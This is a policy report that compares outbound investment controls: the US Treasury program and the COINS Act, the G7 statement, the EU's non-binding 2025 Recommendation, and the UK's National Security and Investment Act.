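# Outbound investment policy among US allies: the G7, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan

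## The US rules and the G7 statement

Outbound investment is investment by a country's residents or companies in businesses abroad. An outbound investment control is a rule that requires notice of certain outbound investments, or prohibits them, on security grounds. Since 2 January 2025 the United States has applied such controls to American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence (AI), and it has asked its allies to write similar rules. That request is based on a joint statement by the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), whose summits the European Union also attends. The leaders agreed in May 2023 that measures on outbound investment "could be important", but it is still unclear how much follows from that wording.

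### What the older tools miss

Governments have long had two tools for keeping sensitive technology away from foreign militaries. Export controls are licensing rules for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and inbound screening is government review of foreign investment coming into a country. If an American venture capital fund buys a fifth of a young chip design company in Shanghai and takes a seat on its board, it needs no export licence as long as it hands over no controlled technology. Inbound screening does not apply because no foreigner is investing in America. An outbound control applies to the fund's purchase of the stake.

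The US Treasury Department, which runs the American program, issued its final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, in 2024. In it, the department argued that American investments in Chinese start-ups are often worth more than the capital alone, because they can also bring "intangible benefits". A respected investor raises a young company's standing, helps to manage it, introduces it to other investors and skilled staff, opens markets and makes the next round of financing easier, none of which an export licensing officer would see.

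Treasury again distinguished the outbound rules from export controls when it declined a commenter's request to take its definition of an AI system from the export regulations. It replied that the outbound rules are meant to keep a country from developing a technology at all, so they may have to cover items that are less advanced than those under export control or that come earlier in the chain of production.

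The idea of intangible benefits also explains some of Treasury's exceptions. The argument is strongest for a venture fund with a board seat and weakest for a passive shareholder, and Treasury drew its exceptions roughly on that basis. An American may buy publicly traded shares in a Chinese chip company, but the exception lapses if the purchase brings rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. A commenter pointed out that Chinese rules for listed companies let holders of 3 percent or less propose directors. Treasury would not count that as a standard protection, because proposing directors goes further than defending one's stake. It did make an exception for an investor in a pooled fund who has a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for a restricted deal, reasoning that such an investor has little opportunity or incentive to help the Chinese company.

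### The US outbound program

The US rules are based on Executive Order 14105, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2023. He declared a national emergency over efforts by "countries of concern" to develop technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses. The only such country he named was China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. Treasury published a full draft of the regulations in June 2024 and the final version that November. They took effect on 2 January 2025 as the Outbound Investment Security Program.

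The duties fall on "US persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American parent company must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making a prohibited deal. An American in a senior post at a foreign firm may not direct such a deal, but can step aside and let colleagues decide. A French or Japanese company is not a US person merely because it owns an American subsidiary or employs people in New York. If no American controls it or directs the deal, it can buy a stake in a Shanghai company that an American fund could not.

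The program covers purchases of equity, some loans that convert into equity, joint ventures, new facilities and certain stakes in foreign funds. It sorts these deals by what the Chinese company does:

- **Prohibited deals** involve the technologies that Treasury considers an especially acute threat. They include nearly all covered work on quantum technology, advanced chips and the software and tools for making them, supercomputers, and AI systems that meet certain tests of intended use or of the computing power used in training.
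- **Notifiable deals** involve less advanced chips and certain other AI systems. The investor may go ahead but must report the deal to Treasury within 30 days of completing it.

Treasury therefore does not approve deals one by one, the way inbound screening offices commonly do. Investors have to work out for themselves which category a deal belongs to, after what the rule calls a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". When the final rule came out, the maximum civil penalty for a violation was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

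According to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the department received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or only about five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors. The count excludes deals that investors abandoned because of the ban or out of caution, so it is a poor measure of how much investment the program has stopped.

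Until the end of 2025 the program rested on the president's emergency powers, and a president could have ended it by revoking the order. Congress changed that with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) interprets the Act as evidence that both parties worry about American capital flowing to countries of concern. Allies therefore probably cannot wait for the program to go away.

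Congress also extended the program to more countries, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). It added high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, which can travel at five times the speed of sound, to the original three sectors. It also let Treasury add technologies, and Treasury has used that power to propose adding biotechnology (press release, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, 2026).

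Treasury published its proposal for carrying out the Act on 22 October 2026. The largest change concerns AI. The present rule prohibits investment in some Chinese AI developers and requires notice for others, whereas the proposal would prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Treasury now calls these "super intelligence" systems, but the definition is far broader than the name suggests. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) lists agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones among the things it would cover. A deal that would otherwise only require notice would also be prohibited if the Chinese company appeared on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Investments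 of $50,000 or less would stay outside the rule, as would many purely financial ones, such as stock purchases.

Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. On 24 October, China's commerce ministry urged the United States to drop the plan, as reported in The News International's *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026).

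Two of the proposed changes would reach further into allied economies than the present rule does. Today an American executive at a European company only has to stay out of prohibited deals. Rhodium Group notes that under the proposal, the executive would also personally have to notify Treasury of any notifiable deal they knowingly directed. The proposal would also cover companies that a Chinese person can control or direct by contract or otherwise, and would take into account a company's main place of business as well as its formal headquarters. Rhodium Group traces this second change to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. Treasury then had difficulty justifying its review of an investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark Capital.

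### What the G7 leaders agreed

The G7 statement predates all of these rules. The leaders issued it in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023, almost three months before Biden signed his order, so at most they endorsed the idea of an American program.

The passage on outbound investment comes at the end of a long statement on economic security, under a heading on preventing the leakage of critical and emerging technologies. Technology leakage is the passing of sensitive technology or know-how to actors who may use it against the home country's security. The G7 leaders (2023) first declared a common interest in keeping a "narrow set of technological advances" with military and intelligence uses from being "fueled by our companies' capital, expertise, and knowledge". Treasury later made a similar argument based on intangible benefits. The leaders then recognized that "appropriate measures designed to address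 risks from outbound investment could be important" as a way "to complement existing tools of targeted controls on exports and inbound investments", so that sensitive technologies do not threaten international peace and security.

The leaders wrote only that "appropriate" measures on outbound investment "could be" important. They set no deadline, listed no sectors, and did not mention China anywhere in the statement. They were firmer about export controls a few lines earlier, where they wrote, "We will further strengthen multilateral efforts". Japan, which hosted the summit, had its own reservations about outbound controls.

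The leaders undertook to share information and experience about the risks and the policy tools for dealing with them, to explain their common goals to the private sector, and to "seek to align our approaches where feasible". They also promised further action on exports and investment where necessary, but "corresponding to the circumstances of each country". A government could keep these promises by copying the American program, or by studying its companies' investments in China, sharing its findings with its partners and concluding that it needed no new law. American officials can fairly cite the statement as agreement that the risk deserves attention, but not as a commitment to legislate.

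### How the United States makes its case to allies

The American case for allied controls starts from the limits of the US rule. Treasury can forbid a US person to invest in a Chinese chip designer, but it cannot forbid an independent investor in London or Tokyo to take the same stake. When investors from other countries replace withdrawn US money or know-how, this is called backfill. With enough backfill, the Chinese company loses little and the American investor loses the deal. Allied controls would block some of this replacement investment. On this view, they are also a natural extension of the allies' existing export controls. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, told Wiseman and Tang that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". A government that accepts this and already controls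 exports to China for security reasons will find it hard to justify leaving investment unrestricted.

The United States also has a commercial reason to want allied controls. The ban on biotechnology deals would keep American drug companies from buying into Chinese research while their European rivals still could, and Rhodium Group reports that Treasury is worried about the uneven playing field. This gives allies little reason to adopt controls themselves, since they would be giving up their own advantage.

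Congress has encouraged Treasury to cooperate with allies on outbound investment, but requires it only to report to Congress. Under section 804 of the new law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), Treasury "should" work with allied governments on compliance, set up ways of sharing information and encourage them to develop similar mechanisms. It also "should" draw up a strategy for this within 180 days of the new regulations and consider offering technical help. Within a year of the regulations, and annually for four years after that, Treasury "shall" report on any strategy and the obstacles to cooperation, and provide a list of the countries to target. If the final rule appears on the last permitted day, the strategy will be due in September 2027 and the first report in March 2028.

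The US program's resources are uncertain. Congress authorized up to $150 million for it, but at the start of 2026 Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The requested money would have to pay for enforcing the rules on American investors as well as for any diplomacy.

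### The third-country exception

The one inducement Treasury itself can offer other countries is the third-country exception in the 2024 rule, which lets it exempt certain deals linked to a country whose own measures address the same risk. Section 850.501(g) of the regulations, reproduced in US Treasury's *Excepted transaction*, sets out the conditions, which apply in stages.

1. The Treasury Secretary consults the Secretaries of State and Commerce and, where appropriate, the heads of other agencies.
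2. The Secretary decides whether to designate the country, taking into account whether it is addressing security risks "substantially similar" to those in Biden's order and related to outbound investment.
3. The Secretary decides which types of transaction qualify. For each type, the security concerns must be ones that the other government's measures are likely to address adequately. Measures that the government "may" take count along with those it has taken, so a legal power to act can be enough.
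4. Treasury announces both decisions publicly. It can withdraw them later.

A deal is exempt only if it involves a person from a designated country and is of an approved type. Suppose Treasury designated the United Kingdom and approved deals in which American and British funds jointly buy stakes in Chinese chip companies. An American fund could then make such a purchase with a British fund without facing the ban or the duty to notify. If Treasury had approved only some other type of deal, the ban or the duty to notify would still apply to the purchase.

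In the preamble to the 2024 rule, the US Treasury named four factors it intended to consider when designating a country. Three concern outbound investment: whether the government has legal authority to regulate it, whether it has a working mechanism that covers chips, quantum technology and AI, and whether it can prohibit deals or require notice of them. The fourth is whether the government can control exports of the same technologies to any recipient in any country. An ally would not need to copy the American rule, and a law that required notice of deals without banning any might be enough. It is doubtful that monitoring, meaning collecting information without the power to stop a deal, would qualify if investors could refuse to answer.

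Commenters to Treasury mostly liked the exception, but some doubted that it would change any government's mind. One argued that it would affect too few businesses in any given country to serve as an incentive. This is a good objection, because the exception relieves only US persons. The ally benefits indirectly, as its companies and funds become easier partners for American investors. That might matter to a financial centre with many joint funds, but it seems unlikely to persuade a government that otherwise thinks outbound controls unnecessary. The same commenter worried that if Treasury gave credit for export controls, a country could earn the exception without any outbound program. The four factors partly address this concern, but Treasury also widened the wording of the final rule so that it could consider a country's full range of legal powers. Other commenters feared that an exception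 for a country with weaker rules would give its companies an unfair advantage.

The 2024 rule created the exception but designated no country, and Treasury was then still planning to publish more about its criteria. The exception is also part of the regulations (Part 850) that the October 2026 proposal would replace with Part 851, so an ally that hopes to qualify will have to check the final rule. Under the COINS Act, Treasury may exempt any category of transactions that it finds to be in the national interest, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). On its face, that power is broad enough to cover deals with designated allies.

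Trade policy may give the United States more leverage than the exception does, because a government with tariffs at stake has a stronger reason to listen than one that would gain only an easier path for joint investments with American funds. Rhodium Group expects the administration to press its trading partners to align their investment screening and export controls with American ones, using the economic security provisions in its recent trade deals, though Rhodium Group describes those provisions as broad.

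## The European Union's review of outbound investment

The European Union has no outbound investment controls of its own. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wants to know whether a risk exists before proposing legislation. It has asked the 27 member states to find out what their companies and funds are investing in abroad and whether any of it threatens European security. National governments had until 30 June 2026 to report, but no findings appear to have become public by early December.

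### From the 2023 strategy to the white paper

The Commission announced in October 2022 that it would explore new tools for outbound investment, according to Bird & Bird's *EU Commission takes cautious steps towards Screening of Outbound Investments*. It returned to the subject in its Economic Security Strategy of 20 June 2023, a month after the Hiroshima summit. According to Linklaters' *The long and complex road to EU outbound investment screening*, the strategy led observers to expect details of a measure. By 12 January 2024, however, Table.Media's *EU Commission plans no law on outbound investment screening* (2024) had cited reports from Brussels that the Commission would publish only a non-binding white paper.

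The European Commission took the risk seriously in its *White Paper on Outbound Investments* (2024). It described some outbound investments as the "reverse side" of exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It also saw that outbound investment could be a way around inbound screening. Suppose a Chinese company tries to buy a German quantum firm and the German government blocks the purchase. The German firm could then form a joint venture with the same company in China and take its know-how there. Export controls might cover some of the technology, but no authority would review the investment.

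No complete data existed on EU companies' investments outside the EU. Using a commercial database, the Commission counted about 12,800 mergers and acquisitions by EU companies outside the EU between 2013 and 2022, worth roughly €1.4 trillion, and 26,000 venture capital deals. It put the total value of the venture deals at €408 million, an average of less than €16,000 each, which is probably a misprint. The United States and the United Kingdom were the top two destinations for both kinds of deal, and together they accounted for at least half of the deals and about 70 percent of the money. The database gave no value for half of the mergers and acquisitions and left out new factories and subsidiaries. Official statistics could not fill the gap because they sort companies by established industries and do not identify new fields such as AI.

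These figures are the best argument for the Commission's caution. Most of the money went to two close allies, and the data could not show how much of the rest involved sensitive technology. Anyone drafting a law in 2024 would have had to guess which deals to cover, and might have burdened harmless business while missing the transfers that mattered. The Commission also wanted governments to try their existing tools, especially export controls, before it designed new ones. But with so little data, a real problem could equally have gone undetected. Several member states acknowledged to the Commission that they might be overlooking risks, since none of them systematically reviewed outbound deals for security.

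The Commission therefore proposed to work in stages. It would consult the public until April 2024 and issue a recommendation that summer. Member states would then monitor investments for 12 months and assess the risks, and in autumn 2025 the Commission would decide whether a policy response was needed. In July 2023 the Commission had set up a group of national experts in export controls, investment screening, trade and foreign affairs, which would help develop a common method.

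### What the consultation returned

Businesses disliked even the monitoring. The Commission received about 15 opinions from business associations, and Agence Europe's *Private sector united against controls on outward investments* reports that none saw any benefit in it. Bird & Bird report that businesses wanted any monitoring to be strictly voluntary. Public authorities were divided about how far to go. Several said that reviewing deals completed since 2019, as the Commission had suggested, was practically impossible, while some wanted eventually to cover all ten of the Commission's listed critical technologies instead of the proposed four. In July 2024 the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, tried to reassure companies that any initiative on economic security would be "targeted", according to Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis advocates targeted approach to economic security*.

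The Commission later summarized the consultation more favourably, writing in the preamble to *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025) that respondents "agreed that there is a need to assess potential risks". This is hard to reconcile with Agence Europe's account, unless the associations accepted risk assessment in principle but opposed the data collection it would require.

The Danish Government's *Written response to the Commission's White Paper on Outbound Investments* (2024) supported the stepwise plan but called its timetable optimistic. Denmark also pointed out that it and other member states had no legal basis for collecting the data, so they would probably have to rely on what companies volunteered. It warned that such data would be biased because companies might not report every critical investment. Companies have little reason to disclose investments that they suspect would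 alarm the authorities.

Denmark wanted a much narrower review. It asked the Commission to cover only those aspects of the technologies that have military or intelligence uses, shorten the period examined and exclude like-minded countries, such as members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

### What the Recommendation covers

The Commission adopted the Recommendation on 15 January 2025, about half a year late and two weeks after the US outbound program took effect. It had narrowed the plan in several ways.

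| | White paper, January 2024 | Recommendation, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology | Semiconductors, AI, quantum technology |
| Completed deals | Since 1 January 2019 | Since 1 January 2021 |
| Research cooperation and movement of specialist staff | Optional monitoring | Only when part of an investment |
| Destinations | All countries | All countries |
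| Time for the review | 12 months | About 17 months |
| Commission's policy assessment | Autumn 2025 | No date |

The three technologies have very different definitions. The semiconductor definition is broad, covering chip design, design software, fabrication, packaging, manufacturing equipment and its core components, and materials such as specialty chemicals and wafers. The European Commission refers to "advanced" semiconductors in the preamble, but the definition has no performance threshold, and a footnote includes memory, analog and power chips. The review would therefore cover a European carmaker's joint venture for simple power chips. The definition of quantum technology covers computing, communications and sensing, also without a threshold.

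The AI definition is much narrower because it covers only generative systems, which produce content such as text or images. A generative system counts if its developers used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, if they trained it in significant part on biological or genomic data, or if they designed it for use in biotechnology, space or defence. Read literally, the definition excludes military AI that generates nothing, such as a drone-targeting system that only recognizes objects.

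The review covers acquisitions that give the investor an effective part in managing or controlling a company, as well as mergers, joint ventures, newly established businesses and some venture capital. It also covers contractual transfers of assets such as patents and know-how, as long as the assets form an identifiable part of a company's operations. A European firm's sale of its chip-packaging process to a Chinese manufacturer could therefore fall within the review even if the firm bought no shares. The review excludes sales of individual dual-use products, which fall under export controls.

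For venture capital, the Commission followed much the same reasoning as the US Treasury and included only money that comes with "intangible benefits". The review covers such an investment only if the investor also has expertise in one of the three technologies or has invested in it before. It excludes non-controlling investments made purely for a financial return, along with bank lending and other secondary financial services.

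The Commission also anticipated some ways around the review. If a Dutch chip company builds a plant in China through its subsidiary in Singapore, the Dutch authorities should treat the plant as an outbound investment from the EU. The same applies to investments through other foreign vehicles or existing joint ventures, and to assets that a company transfers gradually during the review period. Member states should review new and ongoing deals and those completed since 1 January 2021, and may also review earlier deals that particularly concern them.

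Unlike the American program, which names particular countries, the EU review is country-neutral and applies to investments in all foreign countries. Taken literally, this could have officials spending much of their time on deals in the United States and the United Kingdom. To avoid this, the Commission let member states set priorities according to each country's risk profile, including past behaviour and violations of the UN Charter. Russia plainly meets the UN Charter criterion after its invasion of Ukraine. China's priority depends on the national officials who draw up the profiles, though the Commission wants them to coordinate.

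### How member states are to judge the risk

The European Commission asks member states to assess deals case by case, starting with those likely to matter most. They should consider, among other things, how mature the technology is, whether the destination country already has it, where it belongs in the supply chain and how closely research in the field is connected across borders. They should also consider how the actors involved have acquired technology in the past and, where relevant, whether the European company has taken part in EU programmes.

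The most informative of these factors is probably whether the destination country already has the technology. A European stake in a Chinese company adds little if its Chinese competitors already make the same chip, but it could add a great deal if only the European partner knows how to make it. The Commission also wants to know whether EU investments speed up the development of critical technologies in countries that could use them against the EU or international peace. To answer that, officials would have to estimate how the recipient would have fared without the European investor, including whether another investor would have stepped in, which a count of deals cannot show.

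The information that governments should gather includes the parties and their ultimate owners, the approximate value of the deal, voting rights, the products and technologies involved, and the parties' earlier and announced transactions. It also includes any contract terms on research, licensing or the movement of key staff, and any related public funding the investor has received.

### What "non-binding" means

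The Commission issued the Recommendation under Article 292 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under Article 288, recommendations are not binding, so the Commission cannot take a member state to court for ignoring this one, and investors owe no duties under it. Plesner's *European Commission calls on Member States to review outbound investments* notes that governments may ask investors for information. Only national law can oblige a company to answer, and the Commission let each government choose between voluntary and mandatory reporting.

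The Recommendation also gives no one a new power to stop a deal. The Commission asked for monitoring through a time-limited review and expressly left open whether any restrictions would be necessary. Baker McKenzie's *EU issues recommendation on outbound investment screening mechanisms* (2025) therefore goes too far when it describes the Recommendation as urging member states to introduce screening mechanisms.

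A government that does nothing still faces some pressure, because member states report to one another as well as to the Commission and are supposed to name a contact point. But a government without the legal power to demand information could cooperate fully and still learn very little. If the review then found few worrying deals, the Commission would have trouble telling whether few exist or companies did not report them.

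### The deadline and the missing findings

In point 6 of the adopted text, the Commission asks for a progress update by 15 July 2025 and a comprehensive report, including the results of the risk assessment, by 30 June 2026. Some accounts instead give 31 March 2026 as the final deadline, a date attributed to the Commission's press release. European Interest's *Commission’s Recommendation calls on Member States to review the outbound investments* mentions a 15-month review, which would have ended in April 2026, but also a final report by 30 June.

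According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), member states submitted their progress reports in July 2025, and the Commission's fuller assessment was expected to follow the final reports. No final report, joint risk assessment or Commission decision appears to have become public since. It is unclear how many governments met the June deadline.

The review may have produced findings that remain unpublished. The Recommendation does not require anyone to publish the reports, and it allows governments to classify sensitive information before sharing it. Some delay was predictable, since Cleary Trade Watch's *The EU Commission urges Member States to review outbound investments* (2025) forecast no policy decision before the second half of 2026. Still, the Commission is now more than a year behind the timetable in its white paper, and outsiders have no more evidence of the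 risk than they had in 2024.

### What national governments can already do

Some member states had relevant powers or sources of data before the review began. The European Commission singled out Italy, whose 2012 "Golden Power" law lets the government screen limited types of outbound investment for security reasons. Bird & Bird describe the law's effect on outbound investment as indirect because it results from Italy's inbound screening regime. Spain requires investors to report outbound investments for statistical purposes. Germany and Austria run guarantee schemes for investments abroad, which can supply information about the companies that apply. None of these measures gives a government a general power to stop a fund from buying into a Chinese AI company, and how these governments used their powers during the review is not public.

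All member states can use export controls to restrict part of a deal. They can require a licence for an item that is not on the EU's control list by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for certain sensitive uses. Austria, for example, could block the export of a machine that a joint venture in China needs, but the investor could still provide capital and business advice.

### Who has the power to legislate

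An outbound control would involve both EU and national powers, although Dechert attributes the slow progress to investment policy being mainly a national responsibility. Under Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, foreign direct investment is part of the common commercial policy, on which only the EU may legislate unless it authorizes member states to do so. But Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Small venture stakes complicate this further, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the EU's exclusive power does not cover investments made without any intention to influence a company's management.

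The treaties also protect the movement of capital between the EU and the rest of the world. A member state may restrict it on grounds of public security, but the Court interprets that exception narrowly, requiring a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. A government that banned investments without evidence of harm would risk losing in court. This gives the Commission a legal reason to collect evidence first, as well as the policy reasons in its white paper.

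An EU-wide ban would need the unanimous agreement of EU governments under Article 64 if they treated it as a step back from the free movement of capital. If they could adopt it as trade policy, a qualified majority would normally be enough. The Commission has not proposed such a ban, so nobody has had to choose between the two routes.

### Where the legislative effort went

On 3 December 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), a plan in which they told governments and industry to be readier to accept economic costs in return for security. The plan lists the outbound Recommendation among the EU's existing tools, but none of its new measures concerns outbound investment. They include a pilot scheme to identify start-ups vulnerable to hostile foreign takeovers, and monitoring of portfolio investments that fall outside the inbound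 screening system. A passage on technology leakage mentions investment in "sensitive destinations", but the Commission attached no specific measure to it.

Dependence on Chinese suppliers received much more attention. In the December plan, the Commission said it would explore ways to encourage companies in high-risk sectors to buy from at least two suppliers. Six months later, Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner who had signed the outbound Recommendation, promised a new tool for diversifying supplies (Euronews, *Trade commissioner pledges ‘new tool’ to diversify suppliers*, 2026). By September he was planning to ask chief executives about a rule requiring three suppliers for critical imports from China, according to Stanciuc's *EU trade chief will ask CEOs how much decoupling from China* (2026).

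In a single package in January 2024, the European Commission proposed a revised law on inbound screening but only a consultation on outbound investment. The inbound proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1386, which entered into force on 16 July 2026 with an 18-month transition period, according to Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*. It requires every member state to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive sectors, which Weil's *Tighter borders, higher stakes* says includes AI, semiconductors and dual-use goods. National governments still make the final decisions, as A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* explains. The regulation does not cover European investments abroad. Neither would the Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act of March 2026, which would add another review of foreign investment into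 the EU in sectors such as batteries and electric vehicles.

The history of inbound screening suggests that binding outbound rules could take years. The EU's previous inbound regulation, which applied from October 2020, let governments exchange information about investments but did not require them to screen any. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关* that all 27 member states already had a screening mechanism by the time the EU made screening compulsory, the last being Cyprus in April 2026. The EU has no comparable base of national law on which to build outbound rules.

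## The positions of the United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom and Japan both agreed to the Hiroshima statement, but neither has adopted general controls on investment in foreign technology companies. Both have older laws that cover some outbound deals, mainly when technology leaves the country with the money. British ministers have explained how their law applies and why they have not gone further. Japan's position is harder to establish because its government appears to have said much less about outbound investment.

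### Britain's search for evidence

On 8 June 2023, less than three weeks after the Hiroshima summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Biden announced an economic partnership. *The Atlantic Declaration* (Biden administration, 2023), which sets out its terms, commits both governments to the aim of keeping their companies' capital and expertise from advancing the military and intelligence capabilities of "countries of concern". The United States was already working on "a targeted set of controls", while the United Kingdom would consult businesses and investors to "develop an evidence base", with each government following its own timetable.

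Two weeks later, the UK government's *Addressing the national security risks posed by certain types of outbound investment* (2023) assigned the Department for Business and Trade to collect evidence and described openness to trade and investment as fundamental to Britain's prosperity. UK and US officials later reviewed their tools, "including inbound and outbound investment screening", according to the UK government's *Atlantic Declaration Action Plan*.

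Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave the fullest explanation of the British position in a speech at Chatham House on 18 April 2024. He said a very small proportion of outbound investments might present a security problem by helping countries of concern improve their military and intelligence capabilities. But he noted that British investors held £14 trillion of assets overseas, which earned hundreds of billions of pounds a year. He said the bar for intervening was "much, much higher" than for inbound investment, and that he would consider it only in a few critical areas where British money could significantly advance an adversary's most sophisticated technology.

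When the chair asked whether the Americans were pushing Britain into this, Dowden replied that the government based its decisions on Britain's own security interests. He insisted that British policy was "country agnostic", although he expected much of it to concern China in practice.

The government was more candid in a written statement the same day, saying that the available data were "extremely limited" and evidence of the risk was therefore "scarce in the UK" (UK Parliament, *Economic Security*, 2024). Ministers promised to spend 12 months studying the risk with allies and businesses, and to consider whether existing tools could address it. A new team would analyse outward investment in sensitive sectors, and the department would "evaluate whether further powers are required", according to the UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister to boost economic defences against threats*.

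This is a reasonable case for waiting, especially in a country whose financial industry invests so much. But it shares a weakness with the European Commission's case, because scarce data cannot show that the risk is small. The British case also depends on the government finishing the study, and it is unclear whether it did.

The 12 months ended in April 2025, after a Labour government had replaced Dowden's Conservatives. The last ministerial statement on the security risks of outbound investment appears to date from 14 November 2024. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Investment* (2024), the trade minister Douglas Alexander wrote that his department was still talking to businesses and financial firms to understand the risk. No findings appear to have become public since.

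Later statements on related subjects do not fill the gap. In June 2025 another minister, Baroness Gustafsson, wrote that the UK "allows free movement of international capital" (Parallel Parliament, *Overseas Investment*, 2025), but she was describing the economic benefits of investment. She put British assets abroad at £13.4 trillion in 2023, including £4.7 trillion in the United States. The following month, Alexander and the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden answered questions for a whole session of the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK Economic Security* (2025) inquiry. They discussed inbound screening, cyberattacks and supply chains, but apparently not outbound investment.

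In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee compared Britain's economic security policy with those of the United States, the EU and Japan. It found the British approach less coherent and less durable, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Parliament Calls for a New Approach to Economic Security*. The committee also warned that Britain could become the "weak link" in Western defences. The government fully accepted only four of the committee's 25 recommendations. It rejected an Economic Security Bill, preferring to rely on existing laws, according to Beyond the Vote's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026).

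The rejection of that bill removes one obvious way to introduce outbound controls, but ministers have never publicly ruled them out. They said in 2024 that they would decide whether Britain needed more powers, and they have not announced a decision.

### When the NSI Act reaches an outward deal

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) is Britain's main investment screening law. Parliament wrote it chiefly for acquisitions of British companies and assets, but its wording also covers some deals abroad. The UK government's *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions*, from May 2024, explains that an outward deal must meet three tests before ministers can "call it in" for review.

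1. **Control.** Someone must gain control of a company or an asset. For a company, this usually means a stake that rises above 25 or 50 percent or reaches 75 percent. A smaller stake can be enough if it brings material influence over the company's policy, for instance through a right to appoint directors. For an asset, it means a new or greater right to use it or to direct its use.
2. **A connection to Britain.** A foreign company must carry on activities in the UK or supply goods or services to people there. Intellectual property, and land or equipment abroad, must be in use in connection with such activities or supplies.
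3. **Risk.** The minister must reasonably suspect that the acquisition has created, or may create, a risk to national security.

After a review, the minister can clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or unwind it. The power applies to acquisitions completed since 12 November 2020.

The Act's most important use for outbound investment is in joint ventures. Suppose a British chip designer and a Chinese company set up a joint venture in Shanghai, and the British company contributes its designs. The Chinese partner gains access to intellectual property that the British company uses at home, and so gains control of a qualifying asset. The government gives a nearly identical example in its guidance. The Act applies even if the partner has no presence in Britain. The parties do not have to notify the government, but they may do so to find out whether the minister will intervene.

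The UK government's statement on the call-in power, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, defines assets broadly enough to include ideas, information and techniques of economic value. The government also expects to consider whether a deal would let hostile actors build military or technological capabilities that threaten Britain, a concern similar to the one behind the American program. It will take account of any export controls and licences that apply to the asset.

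Ministers first used the Act to prohibit a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The deal involved no British investment in China, but the same power would apply if a British company put similar technology into a joint venture.

The guidance is less clear about intellectual property that a British company owns but no longer uses. One of its examples treats technology as covered because it "originated from a UK-based company". Elsewhere, the government says that an asset does not qualify merely because it was once in the UK. A company that moved an unused patent to China could therefore find it hard to predict whether the Act applied.

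The Act can also apply when a British investor buys a foreign company, but only if that company has the necessary connection to Britain. Having British owners or investors does not by itself create that connection.

| Outward deal | Can ministers call it in? | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| A British chip designer gives a foreign joint venture rights to technology it uses in the UK | Yes | None |
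| A British company buys a foreign manufacturer that supplies British industry | Yes | Only in some sensitive sectors |
| A British fund buys 30 percent of a Shanghai AI company with no activities or customers in the UK | No | None |
| A British fund buys 5 percent of a Chinese company that sells to the UK, and gains no influence over its policy | No | None |
| A British company builds a factory abroad and gives nobody control of an existing company or asset | No | None |

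The American program could cover the purchase of a Shanghai company by an American fund. Under the UK's National Security and Investment (NSI) Act, ministers' power to examine such a purchase depends on whether the company does business with Britain, which has little to do with whether British money would help the Chinese military. A few British customers would be enough for ministers to examine the deal, though they would weigh how strong that connection was, but they could not examine it if the company sold only to the Chinese army. The Act also does not treat an investor's reputation, contacts or management advice as assets, so it does not cover most of what the US Treasury calls intangible benefits.

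Even when the National Security and Investment Act covers a deal, ministers may not hear of it. Buyers must notify the government only of certain acquisitions of companies in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, and never of acquisitions of assets, so a joint venture that transfers valuable know-how can go ahead without notice. Ministers can demand information from British companies when it is relevant to their functions under the Act, but this power probably would not allow a general survey of investments that the Act does not cover.

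### What the 2026 reforms change

On 12 March 2026, the UK government announced changes to its compulsory-notice rules in *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. The announcement did not mention outbound investment. The government planned to extend the rules to large water companies, give semiconductors and critical minerals their own categories, and stop requiring notice when a company merely uses off-the-shelf AI. The semiconductor category would include advanced packaging and some chip design processes.

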